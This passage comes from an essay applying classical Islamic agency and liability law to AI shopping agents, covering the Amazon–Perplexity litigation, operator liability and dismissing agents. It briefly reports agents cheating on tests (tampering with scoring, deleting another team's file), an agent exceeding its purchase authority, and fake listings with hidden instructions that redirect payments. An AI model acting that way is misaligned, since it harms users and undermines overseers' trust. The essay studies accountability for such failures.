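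Permission to exceed an instruction also made more sense when the agent couldn't ask. Urwah had no way to reach the Prophet before the buyer left, whereas an app can send a message and often get an answer within a minute. If its user is asleep and the bargain will be gone by morning, the app could reserve a laptop with a free right to cancel. That is close to Ibn al-Humam's suspended contract, except that the seller has agreed to wait.

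The classical rule can still apply to the operator even if the model follows a stricter one. A company can train its software never to exceed a limit and still owe the user a choice when it does. She may want to keep the $1,200 laptop and get $150 back, and the fact that the software shouldn't have bought it isn't a good reason for the operator to refuse.

### When the shop hasn't agreed

A user's approval can make up for her agent's lack of authority, but not for the shop's lack of consent. This is the problem in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon objects that it never allowed the assistant into its store, whatever the customer wanted.

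In a letter to Perplexity dated 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) wrote that it requires AI agents to act openly in its store, and accused Perplexity of disguising its Comet browser as Google Chrome. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

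On 4 August the appeals court set the order aside, for reasons explained in Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's site, with the assistant as her tool. It added, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service as a contract.

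MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused to reconsider on 10 September. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The case therefore continues, but Amazon has no injunction against Comet.

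Amazon also began blocking Meta's Muse that weekend, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse can't see people's passwords. The August ruling may not help Meta much, because Muse runs on its own computer in the cloud, and Ropes & Gray warn that the result could differ when an AI agent contacts a shop's servers directly.

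Under the Mejelle, an agent does not have to tell the seller that he has a principal, so a sale is not invalid just because the seller did not know about one. But no rule of agency obliges a seller to deal with an agent. If Amazon's conditions bar AI agents and a customer has accepted those conditions, she may break her promise to Amazon by using one, and the hadith that holds Muslims to their conditions would count against her. An operator that knows about such a ban should at least tell her before it uses her account.

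The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, argued in a brief supporting Amazon that the ruling creates "profound uncertainty" about when the operator of an AI tool is liable for what the tool does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). But the court decided only who enters a computer for the purposes of an anti-hacking law, which it read narrowly because a wide reading could have made ordinary users criminals. Whether a company that agreed to shop for a customer must keep to her spending limit depends on what it promised her, and Amazon's case doesn't raise that question. Operators may still be tempted to cite the decision to a customer with an unwanted $1,200 laptop and argue that she bought it herself.

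## Deciding who bears a loss

An agent can follow every instruction and still lose his principal's money, for example if thieves rob him on the way to the shop or a car runs over the laptop he has just bought. In Islamic law, who bears the loss depends on how the agent was holding the property. If he held it as a trustee (*amana*), he is liable to make good the loss (*daman*) only if he was at fault. Agents are trustees, but jurists made an exception for craftsmen who serve the public, and a company that shops for millions of people has a lot in common with those craftsmen.

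### The trustee rule

*Islamic Liability (Ḍamān) as Practiced by Islamic Financial Institutions* (Hegazy, 2008) divides the contracts of Islamic finance into two groups. In contracts of trust, such as agency and partnership, the owner bears the risk while somebody else holds the property. In contracts of liability, such as sale and loan, the risk passes to whoever receives the property.

Article 1463 of the *Ottoman Civil Code* treats whatever an agent receives for the job as property deposited with him for safe keeping. If it is destroyed through no fault of his, he owes nothing. Suppose the user's nephew buys her a laptop for $900 and a car crushes it on the way home. Under Article 1492, she bears the whole $900 loss. The nephew bears it only if he was withholding the laptop until she repaid him. Similarly, a selling agent needn't pay his principal out of his own pocket if the buyer fails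 to pay.

The rule is fair because the agent was carrying the laptop for her. If she had bought it herself, the car would still have crushed it, and she would have had nobody to charge for the loss.

The trustee loses this protection if he is at fault. In AAOIFI's Standard 23, which IM Research reproduces, the faults are misconduct (*ta'addi*), negligence (*taqsir*) and breach of the contract's terms. The Malaysian central bank's policy on agency, in IslamicMarkets' *Wakalah* (2016), lists the same three faults and also requires the agent to compensate the principal for any actual cost she incurs.

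The Mejelle has examples of each. A man who accidentally drops a watch left in his care owes nothing, but he must pay if he treads on it. Keeping somebody's cash or jewels in a stable is negligence. If a man is told to pay a debt only in exchange for a receipt, pays without one, and the creditor then denies receiving the money, he must repay the person who sent him.

A fee may make the rule stricter. Under Article 777, someone paid to look after property is liable if it is lost through a cause he could have avoided, such as theft. Applying this to every paid agent would be a stretch, because the user's $20 pays for finding a laptop rather than guarding one. But an operator that charges a monthly subscription and stores her card details is closer to a paid keeper.

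### Who has to prove the fault

Hegazy explains that a trustee is presumed honest and competent, so whoever accuses him must prove the fault. Under Article 1774 of the Mejelle, a court accepts a trustee's word on oath that he has returned the goods, though he may bring evidence instead. A user who thinks an app was careless would therefore have to prove it, but nearly all the evidence is on the operator's computers.

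The oath doesn't help her much if the software made the purchase. It puts pressure on a human agent because he must swear before God about what he did himself. Under Article 1748, a person who swears about somebody else's act swears only that he has no knowledge of it. A manager at the company could truthfully swear that he knows of no fault, because nobody there looked at the purchase.

Islamic banks have faced this problem from the principal's side. When a bank invests in a customer's business on trust terms, the customer is the trustee and the bank must prove any wrongdoing. Hegazy found that some banks reverse this in their standard contracts, so that the customer must prove he did nothing wrong. They had reason to do this; a former chairman of the Faisal Islamic Bank of Egypt told Hegazy in 1997 that a large percentage of such customers had forged their records to hide profits.

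A savings bank in the Egyptian town of Mit Ghamr fared better in the early 1960s. It financed farmers and small businesses on the same terms, without security, and very few defaulted. Its branches were close to the businesses it financed, and in a rural community a cheat lost his standing with his neighbours. The presumption in favour of the trustee seems to work when the principal can watch him or hear about him, but the user of a shopping app can do neither.

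Placing the burden of proof on the person who held the goods also has an old precedent. In *Al-Kāfi*, a tenth-century collection of Shi'i hadith, Ja'far al-Sadiq, the sixth Shi'i imam, considers a cleaner who says that a customer's garment was stolen from among his goods. The cleaner must prove the theft, and if he does, he owes nothing. He also owes nothing if all his goods were stolen, presumably because a man is unlikely to fake a theft that ruins him.

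A sensible rule for software would require the operator to produce the complete record of the purchase. If the operator can't or won't, the court should presume that it was at fault. Otherwise, the court can fairly ask the user to point to the mistake.

### Why the agent can't guarantee the result

A user might want the operator to promise that she won't lose money, so that the question of fault doesn't arise. AAOIFI bans such guarantees in the contract that appoints the agent.

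AAOIFI's concern about usury doesn't apply to the laptop, because a user who gets a $900 refund for a bad purchase receives no more than she spent. The remaining objection is that a trustee's role conflicts with a guarantor's, since a trustee is liable only for his own faults and a guarantor is liable for the result. This is a weaker reason to deny the user a promise she would like. The Malaysian policy nevertheless keeps the ban for every kind of agency and doesn't let an agent guarantee his own performance.

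Both texts leave ways around the ban. Under AAOIFI's standard, an agent may volunteer a guarantee independently of the agency contract. This is easy to abuse, because an operator could advertise a "voluntary" guarantee on the app's front page to help sell the contract, which would hardly make it independent. In IslamicMarkets' text, an agent may guarantee another party's obligation in a separate contract, so an operator could promise that the seller will deliver. An investor may also ask a third party to guarantee her capital. If the third party is a company, it must be unrelated to the agent. A card company's protection against AI errors, such as American Express has announced, would meet that condition, but a guarantee from the operator's own subsidiary wouldn't.

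The policy also lets the principal take collateral from the agent, which she can use only if he commits one of the three faults. Individual users are unlikely to negotiate for collateral, but a regulator could require operators to keep a fund for the same purpose, which would help when an operator has gone out of business.

The ban covers promises about results, so an operator can still make promises about its own conduct. It can promise never to send two orders for one request, but not that a laptop will last three years. If it does send two orders, it has breached its terms and is liable, as any trustee would be. Many of the errors users worry about are within the operator's control, so it could accept liability for them without guaranteeing results.

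### An invented specification

Language models sometimes state things that aren't in any of their sources. Suppose the app tells the user that a laptop has 32 gigabytes of memory, though the listing doesn't mention memory. She buys it for $900, but it has only 16 gigabytes and is worth $780.

The Mejelle has a close parallel in Article 608. A man gives a tailor some cloth and tells him to cut it for a long coat if there is enough. The tailor says there is and cuts it, but there turns out to be too little, so he must pay. The article classes this as a wrongful act and doesn't distinguish between a lie and a misjudgment. This makes the rule easier to apply to software, because nobody has to decide whether a model can lie. If the user told the app to buy the laptop only if it had 32 gigabytes, the operator should owe her the $120.

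The case is harder if she never mentioned memory and the app gave the figure without being asked. The app hasn't broken any condition she set, so she has to show misconduct or negligence. A human agent who made up the number would be guilty of misconduct, because he would know he had made it up. With software, it is more useful to ask whether the operator took reasonable care to stop invented figures from reaching her. A program can compare each specification on the approval screen with the text of the listing and remove any it can't find. That check is easy to add, so an operator would struggle to justify leaving it out. If the operator had the check and the seller's listing was wrong, the seller is at fault.

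### A duplicated order

Suppose the app orders a laptop from a dealer, and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The app places the order again, and the dealer ships two laptops.

The user asked for one laptop, so the second order was outside the agent's authority and the operator has to take on that order. She doesn't need to prove carelessness. If the second $900 payment overdraws her account and her bank charges her $35, the Malaysian policy's phrase "any actual cost" would cover the charge.

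The operator may still want to pass the loss on, and whether it can depends on what caused the duplicate order. Programmers commonly attach a unique number to each order so that a shop can recognise a repeated request and ignore it. If the app sent the same number twice and the dealer's system filled both orders anyway, the operator has a good claim against the dealer. If the app generated a new number the second time, the operator made the mistake. If the user herself submitted the request again when the screen froze, the app may have done exactly what she asked, though the operator could still have asked whether she wanted two.

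### An attack by a third party

A thief might break into the operator's systems and steal the user's card details. He might also post a fake listing with hidden text that makes the software send him $900 for a laptop that doesn't exist. The thief is liable in both cases, but the user will probably never find him.

The Mejelle's maxims on causation don't settle whether she can claim from the operator instead. In Article 90, one man digs a well in the public road and another makes an animal fall into it. The second man pays, because he did the act directly. With the fake listing, the thief is like the man who dug the well, and the operator is like the second man, because its software sent the user's money to the thief. Article 93 excuses someone who only caused an act, unless he did so intentionally, so an operator could argue that it merely left an opening for the thief. But that maxim is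 about strangers, whereas a trustee has accepted a duty to protect the property and is liable for negligence even if a thief took it.

Under Article 782, that duty means keeping property the way people keep similar things. For card details, this means using the security that careful companies use, such as encryption and limits on what each payment can do. The standard rises as practice improves. Failing to guard against an attack that security researchers described a year ago is like keeping the jewels in the stable, but the user may have to bear the loss from an attack that nobody had seen before.

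Hidden instructions are hard to judge by this standard because developers know about them but have no complete defence. An operator can't claim that such an attack was unforeseeable, but it can limit the damage, for instance by withholding payment from a new seller until the parcel arrives. If such limits were available and the operator didn't use them, it was negligent, even though it couldn't have prevented the model from following the hidden instructions.

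### User, operator or developer

Several parties could have caused the same bad purchase. The user may have typed the wrong delivery address or left her phone unlocked. The operator chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided which checks to run. The developer trained the model and may have told the operator that it was safe for unsupervised payments when it wasn't.

If the operator is the user's agent, the user can claim against the operator without finding out which part of the system failed, because her contract is with the operator. The operator can then claim against the developer under the contract between them. Google, Meta and OpenAI build the models behind their own shopping products, so for their customers the operator and the developer are the same company.

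Under Article 94, nobody is liable for damage that animals do of their own accord, but an owner loses this protection once he knows the animal is dangerous. Under Article 929, if a man has a bull that gores or a dog that bites, and a neighbour has warned him to tie it up, he must pay for the animals it kills after he lets it loose. An operator might cite Article 94 because a learned model also does things that nobody told it to do. If the operator's own tests have shown that the model is dangerous, however, it has been warned as the owner was and loses the protection.

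### Is a known failure rate negligence?

An operator is not negligent merely because it knows its software will sometimes fail, just as a courier company is not negligent merely because it knows it will lose some parcels. Article 609 of the Mejelle allows for unavoidable failures. A shepherd who lets an animal stray must pay if he simply neglected to fetch it, but not if he stayed with the flock because he would probably have lost others by leaving.

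The shepherd is weighing the loss he could prevent against the cost of preventing it. American courts know a similar test from an opinion written in 1947 by the judge Learned Hand. Adapted to a shopping app, it makes the operator negligent for leaving out a precaution if

$$B < (p_0 - p_1) \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution per purchase, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the failure rates without and with it, and $L$ is the average loss from a failure.

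Suppose the app gets 2% of purchases wrong and each error costs the user $150. A second check costing 20 cents per purchase would reduce the error rate to 0.5% and prevent an average loss of $2.25 per purchase, so the operator is negligent if it omits the check. Eliminating the remaining errors would save another 75 cents per purchase. If that would take $5 of human review per purchase, the operator isn't negligent for stopping at the second check.

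A failure rate alone doesn't show whether a company was negligent. A company with a 2% rate may be negligent, while a 5% rate may be acceptable in a company that has tried everything reasonable. Rival products' rates still matter, because they show what was possible.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests, one of which compares how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

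The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 18.6%, although all four models came out within a week of one another. Faisal gives 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to find out whether a model would cheat, and the 8.0% average gives each of them equal weight, however rarely it comes up in practice, so the figure doesn't mean that Gemini 4 Neon spoils one purchase in twelve. The score also leaves out honest mistakes, such as the invented memory or the second order, which may well cost shoppers more than cheating does. It doesn't measure losses in money, and an operator may have added checks that the test didn't include.

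The figures are better evidence about the choice of model. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes in its headline the argument for taking them seriously, that cheating when little is at stake is a warning about settings where more is. This is an inference from the tests, but some of the behaviour does resemble what an agent must not do. A model that fools a scoring program might also report that a laptop meets every condition when it has checked only half of them. Suppose an operator picks a model that cheats in more than half the runs because it is cheaper, when one that cheats in about 1% is on sale. The operator should have to show either that its own checks catch the extra cheating or that the failures don't occur in shopping. It is negligent if it has looked into neither.

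### Craftsmen who serve the public

In the example above, one purchase in 200 still goes wrong even when the operator takes every reasonable precaution. Under the trustee rule, the user bears the $150 loss alone.

Jurists faced a similar problem with dyers, cleaners and tailors. A customer left his cloth at a workshop with other customers' cloth and did not know what happened to it there. *Al-Kāfi* reports that Ali, the fourth caliph, held cleaners and dyers liable as a precaution to protect people's interests. This rule is based on public benefit rather than a clear text. One hadith makes a person liable for what he takes until he returns it, but Lahori, in *Responsibility and Liability of a Hired Worker in Islam*, classes its chain of transmission as weak.

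The Hanafis disagreed about how far the liability goes. Abu Hanifa made the craftsman pay for damage done by his own work, such as cloth torn while he was beating it, but kept the trustee rule for goods lost or destroyed in the workshop through no act of his, such as by theft. His pupils Abu Yusuf and Muhammad al-Shaybani made him pay for those losses too, unless he couldn't have prevented them.

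*The Joint Employee (Ajīr Mushtarak) Guarantees Damage* (2025), a ruling from Jordan's fatwa department (aliftaa.jo), quotes the fourteenth-century Hanafi jurist al-Babarti on the pupils' reason. A craftsman who wants the fees may take in more items than he can look after. Liability stops him from growing careless and gives him a reason to accept only what he can keep safe.

The Mejelle divides hired workers similarly. A private employee works for one employer and is a trustee under Article 610. A public employee is free to work for anyone, and under Article 611 he must pay for any loss his own act causes, even if he did nothing wrong. This wording is closer to Abu Hanifa's position than to his pupils', because it doesn't cover theft or fire.

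The Jordanian ruling concerns a mechanic who tried to start a customer's car, which jumped forward and hit another. It cites Article 611 but concludes that a garage is liable for everything damaged in its custody except in an unavoidable accident, which is the pupils' wider rule. The difference didn't affect the result, since the mechanic had moved the car himself. A separate aliftaa.jo ruling, about a man who roasts other people's walnuts for a fixed wage per kilogram, gives the ordinary trustee rule for hired workers, although he too may work for anyone who brings him walnuts. The question there was who owned the surplus nuts, so the department didn't need to decide which kind of worker he was.

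An operator that shops for the public might belong to either class. As an agent, it is a trustee under Article 1463, but Article 422 lists brokers among the public employees, along with porters, tailors and cab drivers. The articles are easiest to reconcile if each covers a different kind of loss. The trustee rule would then cover harm to the user's property from outside causes, while Article 611 would cover harm caused by the operator's own work.

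The table shows who would bear some losses if the operator had taken reasonable care throughout and the user hadn't made memory a condition.

| Loss | Trustee rule | Article 611 | The two pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app misstates the laptop's memory | User | Operator | Operator |
| A thief takes card details that unusually strong security would have saved | User | User | Operator |
| A thief uses an attack that nobody could have stopped | User | User | User |

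### Should operators be liable like craftsmen?

Al-Babarti's reason applies even more strongly to operators than to dyers. A dyer who took in too much cloth could see it piling up, but an operator can accept a million requests in a day without anyone at the company looking at one. Each new customer also brings in money whether or not the software serves her well. Strict liability would make the company consider the cost of its failures before taking on more customers.

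It would also spread the loss. An operator that paid $150 for one failed purchase in 200 could recover the cost by charging every user 75 cents. Most people would rather pay 75 cents than run a small risk of losing $150, and nobody would have to argue about what the software should have noticed. The maxims in Articles 87 and 88 support the same result, because they place the burdens of a thing on whoever enjoys its benefits.

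Operators have a good reply in Article 15 of the Mejelle, under which a rule that departs from legal analogy can't be the basis for a further analogy. Al-Babarti himself describes the craftsmen's liability as such a departure, which the two pupils preferred because it protected people's wealth. On this view, nobody may extend the rule from dyers to software companies merely because the two are alike. One answer is that Article 422 already names brokers, so no analogy is needed to cover an operator that works as a broker. Jurists could also make a new argument from public benefit, as they did for the dyers.

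The craftsmen's rules also protect things that customers hand over to be worked on. A tailor holds the customer's cloth, but a shopping app may never hold any of the user's property, since the shop charges her card directly. Buying a disappointing laptop is also different from having property destroyed. If operators had to pay whenever a user could have done better, they would be guaranteeing results, which AAOIFI forbids. Liability would have to be limited to definite errors, such as a false specification or a payment to a seller who doesn't exist.

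Ibn Abidin's limits on craftsmen's liability, listed on aliftaa.jo, give operators another argument. A boatman isn't liable for cargo lost to a wave or a gale. He also isn't liable if the cargo's owner or the owner's agent is on board, because then he doesn't have full control. An operator could argue that a user who approves each purchase is like an owner on board. That is fair if the approval screen showed her the problem, but not if the screen stated the wrong memory, because then she couldn't have caught the error by reading it.

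Liability without fault might also make users careless, or drive out small operators that can't afford a run of claims. The first problem is manageable, because a user would still bear losses that she caused herself. For the second, Ja'far al-Sadiq follows the passage about Ali by adding that his own father dealt more graciously with cleaners and dyers who were trusted. A regulator could similarly relax the rule for operators whose records it had inspected and found good. The exception would have to depend on measured failures, since a large company can be well known without being reliable.

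On balance, Article 611 divides liability roughly as it should. The operator controls its software's own mistakes and can include their cost in its fee, so it should pay for them without proof of negligence. It has much less control over thieves and storms, and for those losses the trustee rule is fair to both sides when combined with the operator's duty to show its records. The pupils' wider rule would be justified for stored card details, because the user cannot protect them after handing them over.

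### What modern laws do

Desai and Riedl propose applying an agent's duties to software without making it a legal agent, which keeps the company answerable. Their proposal doesn't settle whether the company should pay when it has been careful and the software fails anyway.

The model law on automated contracting that the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024 covers the user's dealings with the seller. It generally attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it. Its exception for actions that the seller should have known the user did not expect could help with the duplicated order, since a dealer who receives two identical orders from one student within a second has reason to suspect a mistake. The exception does not help her with the invented memory, because an honest seller sees only an ordinary sale. She is then bound to the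 seller, and her claim against the operator depends on other law.

In 2025 the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and academics, published model rules on digital assistants, which aren't binding until a legislature adopts them. They too start by attributing the assistant's acts to the consumer who uses it, and they place separate duties on the company that supplies it. The separation is sensible because the seller shouldn't lose a sale over a dispute between the user and that company.

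The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, already law, comes closest to the craftsmen's rule. It covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product. Manufacturers are liable for damage caused by a defect even if they took every care. So are the makers of defective components, who could include a model's developer. If a defendant defies a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes the product was defective. This presumption solves much of the problem of proof that the trustee's oath leaves open.

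The directive compensates people for injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not for purely financial loss. A user can claim if a shopping app wipes the family photographs on her computer, but not if it pays $900 for a $780 laptop. The Commission also proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but abandoned it in 2025. European users who lose money through a bad purchase therefore still depend on their contract with the operator and on national law.

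Since January 2026, a California statute known as AB 316 has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the defence that the AI is like an animal acting of its own accord. The user must still prove the rest of her case, including negligence where the law requires it, so she may bear the loss if the operator was careful, as she could with a classical trustee.

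## Replacing and stopping the agent

A user who no longer trusts her shopping app, or who has found a laptop elsewhere, will want to stop the app before it buys anything. Under the Mejelle she can dismiss an agent, but the dismissal takes effect only when the agent learns of it. Until then the app can still spend her money, and it can do so for longer if it has handed the job to someone else.

### Passing the job on

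An agent must generally do the work himself. Ahmad and Khan explain that people differ in skill and trustworthiness, and the principal chose this particular agent. The schools allow different exceptions. Hanafis let an agent with absolute authority appoint another. Malikis allow an agent to appoint another only if the task is unsuitable for someone like him, and Shafi'is and Hanbalis require the principal's permission if the agent is able to do the job.

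Under Article 1466 of the Mejelle, telling an agent to act as he thinks fit counts as permission to appoint another agent. A user who types "buy whatever laptop you think best" probably means only that the app may choose the laptop, so an operator should ask her separately whether the app may pass her card number to another agent.

Software developers use "subagent" for an extra copy of a model that does part of a task. These copies aren't second agents if the operator runs them all, but another company that specialises in haggling would be a second agent.

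A second agent whom the first properly appoints works for the principal, and keeps his authority if the first is dismissed or dies. Under AAOIFI's Standard 23, in the text that IM Research reproduces, his appointment likewise doesn't end automatically with the first agent's, though the principal can dismiss him. This suits a merchant who knows both agents, but the user of an app may never have heard of the second one. If she stops her app at 10:00 and the haggling company, which nobody has told, pays $930 for a laptop at 10:30, she has still bought the laptop under the Mejelle.

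The Malaysian policy on IslamicMarkets distinguishes an agent appointed for the principal from a sub-agent whom the first agent appoints for himself. According to the Shi'i manual *Rules regarding agency (Wakalat)*, such a sub-agent loses his authority when the first agent does. Operators should use this kind of sub-agent for shopping, so that stopping the first agent also stops the others. An operator that appoints helpers directly for the user should have to tell them when she stops the agent, and pay for what they buy if it doesn't.

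### How an agency ends

An agency ends when the agent finishes the job, resigns or is dismissed, or when either party dies or loses legal capacity. Standard 23 adds the operator's bankruptcy or liquidation, the loss of the thing the agency concerns, and the end of an agreed term. Once the term ends, the agent may not start anything new, but anything he began before then can still take effect. For example, if the user's instruction expires on 20 August, a laptop ordered on the 19th is hers even if it arrives on the 22nd, unless she also set a delivery date.

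The agency also ends if the principal does the job herself. Suppose she buys a laptop in a shop at noon and forgets to tell the app, which buys another at one o'clock. Standard 23 lists this case separately from dismissal and doesn't require her to inform the agent, so on a literal reading the second laptop isn't hers. Iranian law treats her purchase as an implied dismissal, according to Alizadeh's *An Examination of the Termination of Agency (Wakālah)*, which compares the Hanafi school and Afghan law with the main Shi'i school and Iranian law. Iranian law also upholds what an agent does before he hears of his dismissal, so she would own both laptops. That seems fairer, because only she knew about the first.

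### When a dismissal takes effect

Article 1523 of the Mejelle upholds whatever the agent does before he learns of his dismissal. Under Article 1524, an agent who resigns likewise remains responsible for the job until he has told his principal.

Hanafi jurists required notice of dismissal for two reasons, both concerning harm to the agent. First, dismissal takes away a power he had. Second, an agent who buys in his own name owes the seller the price, so if he were dismissed without knowing it, he might have to pay for goods he bought in good faith for somebody else.

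Ahmad and Khan report, however, that Shafi'is and Hanbalis don't require the principal to tell the agent that he has been dismissed. Alizadeh finds that most Shi'i jurists do require it, but that some hold that the agency ends as soon as the principal dismisses the agent, and others accept a dismissal before witnesses if the principal can't reach him. Standard 23 requires the principal to inform the agent, but doesn't specify who is responsible for a purchase the agent makes before the news arrives.

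Suppose the user taps "stop" at 10:00, the app orders a laptop at 10:01, and the operator's server receives the stop at 10:02. The table shows who is responsible for an order placed just before, during or after those two minutes.

| Order placed | If notice is required | If notice isn't required |
|---|---|---|
| 9:59 | User | User |
| 10:01 | User | Operator |
| 10:03 | Operator | Operator |

The table assumes that the order was otherwise within her instruction and that the operator is her agent. It also follows Standard 23, which leaves an unauthorised purchase with whoever made it. Under the main Shafi'i and Hanbali view, the 10:01 sale would be void.

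Under the Mejelle's rule, then, the user has bought the laptop. She may still be able to cancel, because an order is often only an offer until the shop accepts it. If the shop accepts at 10:05, the operator had three minutes to withdraw the order or at least warn her. An operator that did neither would have been careless, even though the app had authority when it placed the order.

The 10:03 order raises a different problem if the model is filling in a form and doesn't process the stop message until 10:04. The operator is the agent, so the stop should count from when it reaches the operator's system. Iranian legal writing has a similar rule for letters. Once a notice of dismissal reaches the agent's home, the law presumes that he knows of it unless he proves that a sudden event kept him from finding out.

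The reasons for the notice rule are also weaker for software than for a man travelling to market. He can't make the messenger ride faster, but an operator decides how often its software checks for a stop order. If the operator has it check only every ten minutes to save money, the operator should pay for whatever the software buys between the order and the next check.

Four timestamps would settle most disputes: when the user's phone sent the stop, when the operator received it, when the app placed the order, and when the shop accepted it. The operator holds the second and third, and has a stake in what they show. The shop's record is a useful check, but a one-minute gap proves nothing if the clocks differ by two minutes. An immediate receipt showing when the operator received the stop and any order still open would give the user her own evidence.

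### False stops and half-finished purchases

A software agent also has to determine whether an instruction to stop really came from the user. A seller who wants to keep a laptop could plant text on its listing page saying that the user has cancelled.

Under Hanafi rules, a principal can notify her agent of his dismissal by letter or messenger. The messenger can even be a child or a man of doubtful character, because he only carries her words. If the news comes from someone she didn't send, the agent must accept it from two men or from one upright man. Abu Hanifa let the agent disregard a single unreliable informant whom he didn't believe, because he thought such news resembled testimony in court. Abu Yusuf and al-Shaybani held that the agent was dismissed even then if the report turned out to be true, because they considered it ordinary commercial news.

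If an app can't tell whether an instruction to stop is real, it can pause and ask the user. Pausing for a false instruction may make her miss a bargain, but ignoring a real one may cost her $900. Text on a seller's page should never be enough to dismiss the app, though it may be a good reason to check with her.

A genuine instruction to stop can also come when a purchase is half finished. Suppose the app has paid a $100 deposit on a laptop, and the seller will keep it unless the other $800 arrives by noon. Standard 23 makes an agency binding while stopping the work would injure either party, and Alizadeh quotes a rule in Afghanistan's civil code requiring an agent to bring work he has begun to a point where it is safe from loss. Neither rule should let the app spend another $800 to save the $100 deposit against the user's wishes. The app should ask the seller for more time, tell the user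 about the deadline, and leave the choice to her. Switching the software off immediately could be worse, because she might not learn about the deposit until it was gone.

### Why a paid agent can still be dismissed

Standard 23 says that a fee makes agency binding, but it also lists dismissal among the ways an agency ends, and there it refers to its rules on compensation. The two provisions are consistent if "binding" refers to payment, so that the user can withdraw the app's authority to buy but may still owe the fee. If "binding" meant that she couldn't dismiss the app, it could go on spending her money after she had told it to stop.

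Suppose she pays $20 for a 30-day search and ends it after 10 days. She owes the full $20 unless she has a reasonable excuse, such as a run of broken laptops, in which case she owes only for the work done, perhaps $6.67. If the operator quits after 10 days without an excuse, it earns a proportionate fee only if its work was useful to her, and it must compensate her for any actual loss. Under the milder Malaysian policy, when an agency dissolves, the agent gets the market rate, a fair part of the agreed fee, or whatever the parties settle on.

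The full fee makes sense for a human agent who has turned away other customers to keep the month free, but an operator turns nobody away when its software works for one user. A large cancellation charge would also discourage users from stopping an app that was behaving strangely, so the Malaysian rule is the better model for operators.

An operator might instead use its terms to remove the principal's right to dismiss the agent. Standard 23 recognises a promise not to end the agency within a certain period, and Iranian law allows an irrevocable agency as part of another binding contract. Alizadeh accepts this for a specific task over a limited time, but not for a general, unlimited agency, because the principal would give up too much freedom. On this view, a household could not give up its right to dismiss an app that handled all its shopping.

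The firmest limit on dismissing an agent protects third parties. In the Mejelle's example, a debtor pledges property and appoints an agent to sell it if he doesn't pay. He can't dismiss the agent without the creditor's consent, because the creditor is relying on the sale. According to Islamic Finance News, some jurists apply a similar limit when an agent is already dealing with a buyer. The principal can then dismiss the agent only if the buyer agrees to withdraw and gets back any advance payment. So a student who tells her selling app to stop because a friend has offered more may owe something to a buyer who has already paid a deposit.

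### Telling the shop and the bank

An outsider may keep dealing with a dismissed agent because nobody has told him of the dismissal. Khidr's *Cases and Causes of Agency (Wakala) Termination* gives three opinions about a debtor who pays a creditor's former agent. The Hanafis hold that if the debtor knew of the appointment, the dismissal doesn't take effect for him until he hears of it. The Maliki jurist Ibn al-Qasim held that the payment doesn't clear the debt, even if the debtor didn't know of the dismissal. In another Maliki view, the payment clears the debt only if neither the debtor nor the agent knew.

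The Hanafi view works best for shops. If the user has linked an app to her account at a shop, the shop has good reason to accept the app's orders until she or the operator removes the link. Saudi Arabia's central bank, SAMA, has a comparable rule for businesses that serve customers on a bank's behalf. When a bank's contract with such a business ends, the bank must publish a notice where the business operated or tell the public in another way, such as by text message.

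A user who wants to stop an app may therefore have to tell both the app and the bank. If only the app is told, the bank may go on treating its payments as authorised. Blocking the card leaves the app still acting as the user's agent, and it may have another way to pay.

Current products give her some control without a special command. With Muse and Dots she can withhold her approval, but she has to cancel Amazon's automatic purchase in time. The end date and total budget in Google's payment protocol still apply if she forgets about the app, but her signature shows only that she agreed when she signed. If she changes her mind before the end date, the shop or the payment company has to find out.

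The Saudi Ministry of Justice's *Revoke power of attorney* service lets either the principal or the agent end an ordinary power of attorney online, without visiting a notary. A similar register for AI purchasing agents could let a shop check an agent's authority just before taking an order.

There is only indirect evidence on whether the software would stop when told to. Models sometimes exceed their authority, as OpenAI's Operator did when it bought Fowler's eggs. Exceeding a limit is different from ignoring a stop instruction, but it is reason enough not to rely on the model to stop. The operator should use ordinary code to cut off payment as soon as the instruction arrives, whatever the model does next.

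### Orders that outlive the user

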